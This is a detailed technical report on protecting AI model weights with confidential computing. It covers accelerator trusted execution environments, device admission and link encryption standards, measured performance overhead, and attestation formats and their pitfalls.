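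If the claim holds, a developer could spread one very large model over 72 GPUs without sending plaintext between them. NVIDIA would make both the processors and the GPUs, which simplifies procurement but concentrates trust in one company. "Protects memory" could mean encryption or the access rules that Hopper uses, so weights may still be in plaintext in the memory beside the GPU. These are the manufacturer's claims, and the experiments by Gu and colleagues covered only the H100.

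### Native support and bridging

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected boundary. With native support, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. With bridging, the accelerator lacks these features or the operator doesn't use them, and the developer attaches it to a TEE on the processor.

Native support can work with one TEE or two. The processor needs no TEE to keep the weights secret if it only relays ciphertext to the accelerator, but it needs its own if it handles readable weights first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name the H100 as an example of native support, and NVIDIA usually sets it up with two TEEs.

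Bridging also comes in two forms. In one, hardware features in the processor or the hypervisor reserve the accelerator for the TEE. The system might let only certain processor cores reach the accelerator, or set up memory that the TEE can write to but only the accelerator can read. In the other, the whole VM is the TEE and the accelerator belongs to it. This needs no special rule, but it brings the VM's operating system and background services inside the TEE's boundary.

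Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight" because the weights cross from processor to accelerator unencrypted. The developer also has to turn off the accelerator's debugging and monitoring features and isolate its memory another way.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are readable | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Native support, one TEE | Accelerator | The accelerator's maker, its firmware and the code that runs on it |
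| Native support, two TEEs | Processor's TEE and accelerator | The makers of both chips, and all the software in the processor's TEE |
| Bridging, accelerator reserved for the TEE | Processor's TEE, link and accelerator | The processor's maker, the mechanism that reserves the accelerator, the accelerator itself, and anyone who can reach the link |
| Bridging, whole VM as the TEE | Processor's TEE, link and accelerator | The processor's maker, the VM's whole operating system, the accelerator itself, and anyone who can reach the link |

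A developer that relies on the hypervisor to reserve the accelerator is trusting software that confidential computing is supposed to exclude. This might be acceptable as an extra layer in the developer's own guarded building, but it would protect very little on a customer's premises, because the customer runs the hypervisor and can reach the link.

Researchers have tried to use software to make up for security features that accelerators lack in hardware. Gu and colleagues mention SAGE, which used an Intel SGX enclave to check what a GPU was running, and Honeycomb, which analysed GPU programs before they ran to confirm they were safe. A developer can strengthen an accelerator this way, but it would have to maintain the security software itself.

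### Testing the SL5 criticism of Blackwell

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with staff from AI companies and security specialists. The Task Force criticises Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host processor. It wants accelerators to control both functions themselves, so that weights stay safe even if the host is compromised.

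The criticism is partly right about memory isolation. Evidence from the H100 suggests that the GPU enforces its own isolation. Its firmware sets up the protected region, its firewall blocks the host's requests, and its hardware confines programs to the region. A hypervisor would have to defeat at least one of these protections to read the GPU's memory, whatever changes it made to the processor's page tables.

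But the GPU takes its instructions from the confidential VM. The driver in the VM shares with the GPU the secret from which all the session keys derive. Software in the VM also checks the GPU's attestation and decides when the GPU may start work. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM undermines the GPU's protection too. An attacker who used a flaw in SEV-SNP or TDX to get inside the VM could also take the weights from the VM's memory without attacking the GPU.

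The criticism seems right about checks of code. The GPU verifies that its firmware comes from NVIDIA, but a model runs on the GPU as a series of small programs called kernels, which the developer's software supplies. The GPU uses session keys to check that commands came from the VM unaltered, but this does not show whether the developer approved the kernel. An attacker in control of the VM could send a kernel that copies weights to an output buffer, and these checks would not block it. Only the processor's measurement of the VM's software guards against this.

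Much of NVIDIA's software for running kernels is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how it probably works, and they marked the security of that route as unknown. They also did not test a Blackwell GPU. Still, NVIDIA requires a TDX or SEV processor for both Hopper and Blackwell, and its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. Blackwell's option for a direct encrypted link also depends on the processor, because it extends the processor's TEE to include the GPU.

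How much this matters depends on the attacker. A dishonest cloud administrator would need a working exploit to get past the processor's TEE, and installing updates promptly might block it. The SL5 draft addresses an OC5 state operation, which could plausibly find a new flaw. For that attacker, the processor is an extra target that the developer would be better off without.

### Leaving the processor out of the trusted base

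Ascend-CC (Dhar and colleagues, 2024) is a research design for Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. The SL5 Task Force cites it as evidence that an accelerator can protect weights without relying on the processor.

The accelerator, not the host, controls who can reach its memory. In the version the Task Force wants, the accelerator cuts off the host's access before decrypting incoming data and encrypts the results before restoring access, so the host can never read memory that holds plaintext.

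The accelerator's firmware also checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. Without this check, a hostile host could move weights into an output by combining approved operations in a new order, even if the accelerator runs only signed code. Each operation may be harmless alone. The Task Force calls this a composition attack and says that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

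Unlike Blackwell, this design would keep a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP from exposing the weights, but it would give developers less flexibility. A service that runs one fixed model could approve its sequence of operations in advance, but researchers who train, adapt or inspect a model change their operations constantly. The Task Force lists the feasibility of sequence checks for such work as an open question. It also suggests an approach that needs no change to the chip, in which the developer fuses a model's operations into a few large kernels and verifies that no kernel or combination of kernels can leak weights.

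Removing the processor from the trusted base also makes the accelerator's firmware more important, because nothing else would catch its errors. The design does not by itself stop someone who opens the chip, and it is still a research project that developers can't buy. Among commercial products, NVIDIA's two-TEE arrangement is the closest well-documented option.

### What the other accelerators offer

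Frontier developers use chips from several companies. Anthropic trains and runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, according to elsiejang1. OpenAI made agreements with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025. If a developer copies the same weights to several kinds of chip, a thief can target the kind that protects them least.

The table gives the latest dated information for each product. The NVIDIA rows come from the company's own statements and the others from elsiejang1's survey, so a buyer should ask AMD, Google and Amazon for a current written statement.

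| Accelerator | Protection for weights in use | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Isolation and attestation on the GPU; needs a TDX or SEV processor; unencrypted NVLink | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | As Hopper, with encrypted NVLink among up to eight GPUs | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA claims one protected domain for 72 GPUs and 36 processors | 2026 |
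| AMD Instinct | No TEE on the GPU; AMD's SEV-TIO can attach the GPU to a confidential VM over an encrypted link | 2026 |
| Google TPU | No confidential computing on the chip; the seventh generation has a root of trust, secure boot and controls on debugging | October 2025 |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No documented equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode; Amazon's Nitro system isolates the platform and checks software before it decrypts weights | 2026 |

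elsiejang1 distinguishes Google's and Amazon's chips from NVIDIA's mainly by their lack of memory encryption on the chip. That can't be the real difference if, as the same explainer says, the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either. What NVIDIA offers and the others apparently lack is an accelerator that shuts out the host by itself and signs evidence that it has done so.

elsiejang1 also treats AMD's arrangement as the bridging that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The comparison is fair in one way, since the developer depends heavily on the processor's TEE, but SEV-TIO encrypts and authenticates the link. It therefore closes the gap that made Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight". AMD's newer Helios rack emphasises open standards for connecting accelerators, according to VentureBeat, and an open connection standard does not in itself isolate weights.

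A developer using Trainium mostly relies on Amazon to isolate the weights. Amazon designed Nitro so that its own staff have no way into customers' machines, and wrote that guarantee into its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite that review, but note that outsiders find it difficult to verify such controls. Amazon's assurances may be enough for a developer mainly worried about outside hackers, but are less useful to one that wants proof from the chip that Amazon can't read the weights.

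A buyer considering Intel's accelerators, or any other chip outside the table, should find out whether the accelerator isolates its own memory, whether it signs evidence that a remote party can check, and which processor it needs. The buyer cannot infer these facts from TDX support on an Intel processor used with the accelerator.

A developer can reserve its most sensitive weights for chips with confidential computing, but that becomes harder as it buys more kinds of chip. In May 2024, Google DeepMind listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of the highest security level in its safety framework. But at an industry workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that more demand might put it on the company's roadmap.

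## Admitting an accelerator and encrypting its links

Even strong isolation on an accelerator doesn't protect weights sent to the wrong device. The hypervisor decides which devices a VM gets, so a dishonest operator could attach a fake GPU, a real one with confidential mode off, or a real one with a recorder on the connection. A confidential VM therefore has to check the device and encrypt the link before it sends any secrets.

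Three standards cover admission and link encryption for PCI Express (PCIe) devices. DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) establishes what the device is and what firmware it runs. PCI-SIG's Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), also from PCI-SIG, locks the device's settings and controls when the device may access a VM's private memory. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes TDISP as an optional extension, so a product can comply with the PCIe specification without it.

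### How a VM comes to trust a device

The procedure needs a trusted component at each end of the link. The server has a TEE security manager, which on AMD machines is firmware in the chip's security processor. The accelerator has a device security manager. The hypervisor passes messages between the two. A guide for device makers by Intel (2023) sets out the sequence:

1. **Identify the device.** The server's security manager opens an SPDM exchange with the device. The device returns a certificate that leads back to its maker, along with measurements of its firmware and configuration.
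2. **Agree on a session key.** The two security managers run a key exchange and encrypt their later messages with AES-256-GCM, a cipher that also detects tampering. The hypervisor still carries the messages but can't read or alter them.
3. **Encrypt the link.** The server's security manager sends the IDE keys to the device over the SPDM session and loads matching keys into the processor's PCIe port. Hardware at both ends then encrypts and authenticates each packet. One bit in the packet marks whether it came from a TEE.
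4. **Lock the configuration.** The hypervisor finishes setting up the device, and the server's security manager sends a lock request. The device drops unfinished requests from before the lock and blocks access to its protected memory.
5. **Check the device.** The confidential VM receives the certificate and measurements and applies its own policy. Intel's example policy requires a certificate from a trusted root and measurements that match the maker's latest reference values.
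6. **Start the device.** If the VM accepts, it sends a start request, and the device enters a state called RUN. Only in this state can the device read and write the VM's private memory, and it must do so over the encrypted link with the TEE bit set.

The lock comes before the check so that the hypervisor can't change the settings after the VM approves them. The device also issues a nonce when it locks, and the start request must include it. If the hypervisor unlocked and relocked the device in the meantime, the nonce would no longer match. The chip-design company Cadence lists a nonce mismatch among the errors that TDISP reports.

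Link encryption alone would not be enough. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues point out in *ACAI*, a research design for attaching accelerators to Arm's confidential VMs, that a hypervisor can access the keys in ordinary IDE. The hypervisor could also change the tables that control which memory a device can reach, letting a device it controls read a VM's data. TDISP addresses this by requiring the same SPDM session to handle both the IDE keys and the device's settings, and by giving the VM the final decision on whether to start using the device.

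Accepting a device also enlarges the VM's trusted computing base, which according to Intel then includes the device's whole security manager, even if the VM uses only one of several interfaces on the device. The check usually runs in one direction only, because the server's security manager may be software with no certificate to show the device. A genuine GPU might therefore accept commands from an impostor VM. This doesn't expose the weights as long as the key service does not release their key to that VM.

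"Supports SPDM" on a product sheet is too vague to guide a purchase. Intel requires SPDM version 1.2 for devices that use TDISP, while NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes version 1.1 on several of its network devices. SPDM also leaves many choices to the device maker. The Open Compute Project's SPDM profile and an IETF profile for device assignment are meant to narrow those choices.

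### The older method: staging buffers

The first confidential VMs did not let devices access their private memory, so a GPU had to exchange data with the VM through a staging buffer (or bounce buffer) in ordinary memory that the hypervisor can also read. The VM's driver and the GPU encrypt everything they put there with keys they set up over an SPDM session, so the data stays secret without IDE or TDISP.

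Sridhara and colleagues count three copies and two software encryption steps for each transfer through a staging buffer. Direct access needs one copy and no software encryption, because the hardware encrypts the data. The difference matters most when a lot of data moves. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB/s through the buffers to one B200 GPU. The driver used one processor core per GPU for encryption, and adding threads did not help. With 16 threads, the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s.

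Staging buffers do have a security advantage, because the device never touches the VM's private memory. A compromised network card can misuse only what the VM puts in the buffer. Direct access exposes private memory to the device. This adds little risk for a GPU that will hold the decrypted weights anyway, but a developer might reasonably keep network and storage cards on staging buffers for longer.

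Both methods leak some metadata. A hypervisor can see the size and timing of transfers through staging buffers, and standard IDE leaves packet headers readable. PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header, which reduces the header leakage if both ends support it. Link encryption does not protect against attacks on the server's memory bus.

### Which products support direct access

As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the processor and the GPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them must pass encrypted packets through. If any of these components lacks this support, the system falls back to staging buffers.

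Intel's version of direct access is TDX Connect. In *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, AnandP reported hardware support on many Xeon 6 processors but expected operating systems and devices to be ready only later in 2025. NVIDIA planned to support TDX Connect on Blackwell, and Microsoft committed to supporting it on future Azure machines. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid found that their Xeon 6 server with eight B200 GPUs still used staging buffers, and wrote that the hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping on that system.

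AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. The Linux kernel source had code for it by April 2026, but only for a first phase, in which the server authenticates the device and encrypts the link. A proposed patch, *PCI/TSM*, separates this host-side work from the lock and start steps, which the VM takes the device through.

| Product | Method | State |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Staging buffers | In use; NVIDIA lists the eight-GPU mode as generally available with CUDA 12.8 |
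| NVIDIA Blackwell | Staging buffers; NVIDIA also describes direct access | Asad and Grunseid's B200 server still used staging buffers in June 2026 |
| Intel Xeon 6 | Direct access through TDX Connect | Hardware support on many models; Intel lists a new software interface dated September 2026 |
| AMD processors with SEV-TIO | Direct access | Linux support at its first phase in April 2026 |
| Arm CCA | Direct access | ACAI ran on a simulator |

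A buyer can use Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* to test whether a device's implementations of SPDM, IDE and TDISP work with Intel's processors.

### Links between accelerators

GPUs that share a model exchange data constantly. In tensor parallelism, a common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results after each step. These results are not weights, but a thief who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle calculate its weights, so the traffic between GPUs also needs protection.

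Blackwell's limit of eight GPUs for encrypted NVLink is too low for the largest models. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, so eight hold about 1.46 TB. A model with two trillion parameters at one byte each needs 2 TB for its weights alone, which takes at least 11 GPUs.

Connecting two servers is harder. High-speed clusters normally let a network card read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. Data has to go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU, with staging buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect this to complicate designs in which separate servers process the prompt and generate the answer, but they did not measure the effect.

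For PCIe, the standards require the two security managers to hold the keys and forbid the hypervisor from holding them. NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, so a developer has to ask NVIDIA which component generates the NVLink keys, where they are stored, and whether any software on the host can read them. Without those answers, the developer can't rule out that a host administrator has the same access to NVLink keys that Sridhara and colleagues warn about for IDE.

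In a rack such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, data between GPUs passes through NVLink switches. If the GPUs encrypt their traffic end to end, a switch only relays ciphertext. A switch that adds up data from several GPUs would have to read it, and so would need to be inside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch can sign evidence of its identity and firmware, which a verifier can check along with evidence from the GPUs and processors. The verifier needs reference values for every type of component in the rack, and a failure in one component can hold up the rest.

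The encryption must also keep up with NVLink's bandwidth, which VentureBeat gives as 1.8 TB/s per GPU on a Blackwell rack and 3.6 TB/s on a Rubin rack. NVIDIA says Rubin's confidential mode performs comparably to unencrypted operation, but the measurements below cover eight GPUs at most.

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink, backed by AMD and other companies. The same questions apply to it and to the private links between Google's and Amazon's chips. A specification may define encryption that a particular chip leaves out or that an operator turns off, so the buyer needs evidence that encryption is on.

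### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each test on the same server with confidential mode on and off. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in the result. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single H100 on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work at Anonym, a part of Mozilla that sells neither chips nor cloud servers. NVIDIA published its own figures for a B300 server.

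| Hardware | Model and load | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% fewer tokens per second; first token 22% later | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% fewer tokens per second; first token 28% later | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, standard software | 39% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
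| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once, patched software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200 | Same model and load | About 3% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200 | Same model, 256-token answers | 14% fewer tokens per second | Asad and Grunseid |
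| 8 B200 | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | Each step takes 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second | NVIDIA |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode. The table divides by the normal speed, as the other studies do. In confidential mode, the larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on similar machines. They ran the test with Secure Boot off and did not record where the time went, so it is unclear how much of the loss better software would remove.

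NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance. Its own table supports this for some loads but shows a 7.5 percent loss with 1,024-token prompts and 128 simultaneous requests.

### Why the cost falls on transfers

A GPU does its arithmetic on decrypted data, so encryption slows only data transfers to and from the GPU. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed in confidential mode. Phala works in confidential computing and so has an interest in this result, but Asad and Grunseid found the same pattern on the B200.

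Most of the slowdown from confidential mode on a single GPU comes from sending instructions rather than data. Each time the processor gives the GPU a job, the command crosses an encrypted channel. On a B200, confidential mode raised the time this takes from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The extra 12.25 microseconds can add up because a serving program may submit hundreds of jobs to produce one token for each user.

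Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, with a batch of eight requests, shows how this adds up:

- **Normal time per step.** The GPU produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step makes eight tokens, one per request, so it took 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 milliseconds.
- **Added time per step.** The program submitted about 185 jobs per step. The extra time is 185 × 12.25 microseconds = 2.27 milliseconds.
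- **Predicted speed.** A step should take 4.51 + 2.27 = 6.78 milliseconds, which gives 8 ÷ 0.00678 = 1,180 tokens per second.

The measured speed was 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of about a third. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper also works back to the figure of 185 from the measured slowdown. But a separate test with no serving software supports the explanation. In that test, confidential mode slowed a whole step by only 4 percent when the step was recorded as one job that the GPU could replay, compared with 141 percent when the processor submitted every job separately.

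The 2.27 milliseconds stays roughly the same as the batch grows, so its share of each step shrinks. Asad and Grunseid estimate that the share would fall towards 15 percent at production batch sizes. On an eight-GPU setup, they measured about 31 microseconds per job, so the calculation probably understates the overhead on larger systems.

The 39 percent loss on Qwen3-8B has a different cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode made the program wait for each copy, which left the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed almost all the loss. Developers comparing quotes therefore need to know which software version each vendor tested.

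Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. On B200s, it cut direct transfer speeds by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The combined speed of an operation that sums data across GPUs fell 16 percent, from 185 to 156 GB/s, although the paper's table lists the drop as 10 percent. Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which an NVLink switch sends one GPU's data to several others at once.

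How much link encryption slows inference depends on the workload. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so requests with long prompts and short answers slow down the most. Longer answers spread that overhead over more tokens. Splitting a model across fewer GPUs also reduces the slowdown. Encryption slowed MiniMax-M2.7 half as much on four B200s as on eight, and the four GPUs still produced 94 percent as many tokens.

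Loading the weights is slow, but a service does it rarely. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB/s from processor to GPU in confidential mode, against 51.6 GB/s normally, so 100 GB of weights would take 29 seconds to load instead of 2. At the roughly 10 GB/s they measured in another test, loading would take 10 seconds. The delay would matter more for services that often swap models in and out of a GPU.

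Direct access should reduce the overhead from staging buffers, but it won't remove the overhead from encryption between GPUs. Sridhara and colleagues estimated an average slowdown of 43.5 percent for GPU programs on ACAI, even with direct access. They had to use a simulator and an older Arm board, so that figure is weak evidence of how current products perform.

### Signs that protection has failed

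A device that leaves the locked state without permission enters the ERROR state. Causes include a change to the device's settings, a reset, a corrupted packet, the end of the SPDM session or a failure of link encryption. The device must immediately stop exchanging private data and must not expose the data it holds.

The device doesn't send an alarm when an error occurs, however. Intel explains that an attacker on the link could block or delay the alarm, and the VM might use bad data before it arrived. Instead, the VM's reads from the device usually return all ones, such as 0xFFFFFFFF for a 32-bit value. Because a register could hold that value legitimately, Intel advises device makers to reserve it for errors. The VM can also request the device's state directly. After an error, the host has to stop the device, which clears its secrets. The VM should then repeat the full check before sending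 the weights again, because software that reconnects automatically without it would defeat the purpose of the lock.

An unencrypted link may be harder to spot. An IDE connection counts as insecure until encryption is switched on, even if both ends already have their keys. Under TDISP, a link that becomes insecure also puts the device into ERROR, so the symptoms above appear in the VM. Hopper's eight-GPU mode gives no such warning because it leaves NVLink unencrypted by design. A key service that requires encryption between GPUs must check the mode and GPU generation reported in the evidence.

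Old firmware can pass an identity check because the chip is genuine and its measurements may match a real release, but that release may have a known flaw. Besides keeping its reference values current, the verifier can reject firmware whose security version number is below a minimum. The maker raises this number when it fixes a vulnerability.

The firmware can also change after the check, because some devices can install updates while they run. TDISP has a setting that forbids this while the device is locked, but an urgent fix then has to wait until the VM releases the device. If updates are allowed, the VM may use firmware it never approved, so it should request fresh measurements after every update.

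## Collecting and checking attestation evidence

Many of the chips in an AI server can sign a report about themselves, but a key service needs one answer about the whole machine. A verifier produces that answer by gathering the reports, checking that they are fresh and belong together, and comparing them with known-good values. The IETF is writing formats for the three messages in this exchange and has finished one of them.

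### Three messages and their formats

| Message | Format | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | Signed claims about a device or its software | RFC 9711, Proposed Standard, April 2025 |
| Reference values and endorsements | Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | Known-good measurements and the maker's statements about a device | Draft 11, July 2026 |
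| Attestation result | EAT Attestation Result (EAR) | The verifier's ratings and the context behind them | Draft 4, May 2026 |

Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define an EAT as a message made up of claims, with protection against forgery and tampering. It can use JSON, a text format, or CBOR, a more compact binary one. These claims matter most for model weights:

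| Claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | The fresh value that shows the token is not an old copy, with at least 64 bits of randomness |
| `ueid` | A permanent identifier for one individual device, like a serial number |
| `oemid` and `hwmodel` | The manufacturer and the hardware model |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging features are on or off |
| `measurements` | Hashes or inventories of the software, which the device itself produces |
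| `measres` | The result of comparing measurements with reference values: success, fail, not run or absent |
| `submods` | Claims or complete tokens from the device's components |

These claims are all optional, so a product can produce valid EATs that leave out a fact the key service needs. A receiver also normally ignores claims it doesn't recognise. The developer therefore has to list the claims it requires, usually in a profile, a document that narrows the format to one use. EAT also sets no minimum level of security for the device. The key that signs the token may sit in a tamper-resistant chip or in ordinary software, and the verifier needs the maker's endorsement to know which.

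The `dbgstat` claim shows how precise a policy has to be. It has five levels, and the second, "disabled", means only that debugging is off now. Someone could have turned it on earlier, copied secrets and turned it off again. The third level, "disabled since boot", rules that out, and the attestation framework by Spina and colleagues requires it of the processor. The two highest levels cover permanent disabling, with or without an exception for the manufacturer.

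*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM; Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies a CBOR format in which a manufacturer, distributor or device owner writes endorsements and the reference values that a verifier compares with evidence. According to NVIDIA, the CoRIM for its ConnectX-8 network adapter includes hashes of firmware and of configuration settings, firmware version numbers, security version numbers that help a verifier reject old releases, and codes that identify the vendor and product.

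The CoRIM draft is 147 pages long, and the working group has planned to split it to make it more readable. A reviewer from the IETF's operations directorate also found issues in January 2026 with the ninth revision by Birkholz and colleagues. The format could still change, so a buyer whose supplier promises CoRIM support should ask which revision the supplier means.

The verifier's result can also be an EAT, because the same claims may appear in evidence or in a result. The two differ in who signs them and what the signature means. A verifier might check a claim, copy it into the result unchecked, or replace it with something it looked up. Lundblade and colleagues set no rules for this, so a key service has to know its verifier's policy before relying on any field in the result.

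*EAT Attestation Results* (EAR; Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) puts the verifier's findings into a "trustworthiness vector", a set of ratings in a common form, so that a key service can apply one policy to results from different kinds of hardware. An EAR also includes details of the appraisal, which let an auditor reconstruct the basis for a decision. The draft is waiting for a document it cites.

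In practice, evidence does not always come in these formats. Spina and colleagues count raw hardware reports and cloud platforms' own tokens among the formats in use, and they plan to move their framework (version 0.9.6, May 2026) to CoRIM later. For now, a developer with several kinds of hardware will probably need separate code to read the evidence from each.

### Combining reports from a processor and its accelerators

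Composite attestation covers several components, such as a server's processor and its GPUs. EAT handles it with the `submods` claim, which can represent a component in three ways. If the component has no signing key, its claims go into the main token under the main signature. If it has a key, its own signed token goes inside the main token. The main token can also hold only a hash of the component's claims, which are sent separately.

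The nested token is safer for an accelerator that holds weights because it carries the GPU's own signature, which is much harder to forge. Claims without their own signature are only as reliable as the environment that wrote the main token, so an attacker who controls that environment can falsely report that the GPU is healthy.

Components don't inherit claims from one another, so if the processor reports that debugging is off, the verifier must not assume the same of the GPU. Lundblade and colleagues require every component to report its own debug status, even when one debugging port serves the whole chip.

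Spina and colleagues pair the GPU's report with the processor's because the two chips sign with keys from independent makers. The GPU's report gives the chip's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential mode is on. The verifier rejects versions below a set minimum.

The scheme's `gpu_required` setting controls whether GPU attestation is mandatory. If a deployment leaves it optional and no GPU is present, the GPU check returns "N/A" and doesn't affect the overall verdict, so a host that hid its GPUs from the verifier might pass. To protect weights, the developer should set `gpu_required` to true and fix the number of GPUs it expects.

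The framework also calls for a claim that GPU memory encryption is enabled, which fits the H100 badly because its memory is apparently unencrypted. A verifier that treats "confidential mode on" as "memory encrypted" could record a protection that the chip doesn't have.

The reports also leave out the weights themselves, though their measurements cover the programs that will handle the weights. Weight files can exceed 100 GB, and Spina and colleagues say that hashing them at every start would cause an unacceptable delay. They instead rely on authenticated encryption, which detects any change to the ciphertext during decryption, and recommend recording the resulting digest as evidence.

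### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Valid reports from a processor and a GPU don't show that the two chips are connected to each other. Suppose a dishonest operator starts the developer's approved VM on a genuine processor but gives it a device that the operator controls. When the VM requests evidence from the device, the operator supplies a report from a real GPU in another server, with confidential mode on and current firmware. The processor's report passes because the VM is the approved one, and the GPU's report passes because the GPU is real. If these are the only checks, the key service releases the key and the VM sends the weights to the operator's device.

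If the verifier doesn't control the GPU's nonce, the operator can even use a report that it recorded last week. Spina and colleagues address this by requiring the GPU's nonce to be a deterministic function of the same inputs as the processor's. Their example inputs are the verifier's random challenge and a hash of the public key that secures the server's network connection. Call the challenge N and the hash K. One way to meet the rule would be:

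- **Processor nonce:** SHA-256 of the word "cpu", K and N
- **GPU nonce:** SHA-256 of the word "gpu", K and N

The verifier chose N and can obtain K from the connection, so it calculates both nonces itself and compares them with the signed reports. A report that a GPU signed last week or for another server's session contains a nonce based on a different K or N, so the verifier rejects it.

The draft words this rule as a "MUST" but puts it in a section marked as informative, which means the section offers guidance rather than requirements. A supplier could plausibly claim to follow the framework without following this rule, so a developer should write the rule into its own policy.

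The shared nonce, which Spina and colleagues say prevents replay across devices, stops the operator from reusing recorded reports but not from relaying a request live. The VM has to send the GPU's nonce to the device it wants to check. The operator's device can forward that nonce to the real GPU in the other server, which will sign it as usual, and then return the fresh report. Every nonce matches, even though the GPU that signed is not the device that will receive the weights.

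To catch live relaying, the VM has to tie the report to the channel that will carry the weights. SPDM makes this possible because the device proves its identity with a certificate when it agrees on a session key. If the VM confirms that the same chip agreed on the key and signed the report, only that GPU can decrypt what the VM sends, even if the operator relays it. A developer should ask which component makes this comparison and check that the VM's measurements cover that component.

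Using a different nonce for each request doesn't stop one GPU from producing the reports for several, because the same chip can sign all of them. The verifier has to compare the devices' identities, using the `ueid` claim or the signing certificates, and reject duplicates.

Attestation evidence also doesn't show where a GPU is or what happens to it after it signs the report. A genuine chip on a workbench, within reach of someone with a probe, produces the same report as one in a guarded data center.

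### Whose signature the relying party trusts

Evidence reaches a key service through a chain of certificates or a signed token, and any organisation along the way could make a mistake or lie. Spina and colleagues group these paths under three types of trust anchor.

| Type | How the evidence gets its authority | What the relying party trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | Certificates lead from the chip to its maker's public root, as with AMD's and Intel's processors | The chip maker's certificates |
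| B, provider-mediated | The cloud provider adds its own credential, or runs a service that checks the report and usually signs a token | The chip maker's certificates and the cloud provider |
| C, vendor-service-mediated | The chip maker runs an online service that issues the token or certificates | The chip maker, both as manufacturer and as operator of that service |

One server can mix types, such as Type A for the processor and Type C for the GPU. The framework requires the attestation data to disclose the type of each piece of evidence, so that each relying party can decide what to accept. In its terminology, a "Provider-Independent" policy accepts only Type A, a "Provider-Inclusive" policy accepts all three types, and a "Provider-Limited" policy falls in between.

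Spina and colleagues say the types are not a ranking, but some protect much better than others against a particular threat. A developer that uses TEEs because it distrusts its cloud provider gains little from Type B, since a dishonest provider could vouch for its own machine. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a post on the practitioner's blog Unmitigated Risk, makes the same objection and proposes an independent verifier, such as Intel's Trust Authority. For Intel's own processors, that service would be Type C.

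Type C requires relatively little additional trust, because a chip maker that wanted to forge evidence could already do so with its root keys. But an online service has to sign tokens continuously, which gives hackers more chances to reach it than to reach a root key kept offline. An outage could also stop a developer's servers from starting. Type A avoids both problems but requires running a verifier and finding the reference values.

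For GPUs, the type of evidence depends on which signature the developer checks. Spina and colleagues let the verifier check either the vendor's published token keys or its certificate chain. They give a token from NVIDIA's attestation service as an example of a report signed by the GPU's root of trust, but the service signs that token, so it is Type C by their definition. A developer that wants Type A evidence should ask for the report that the GPU itself signed.

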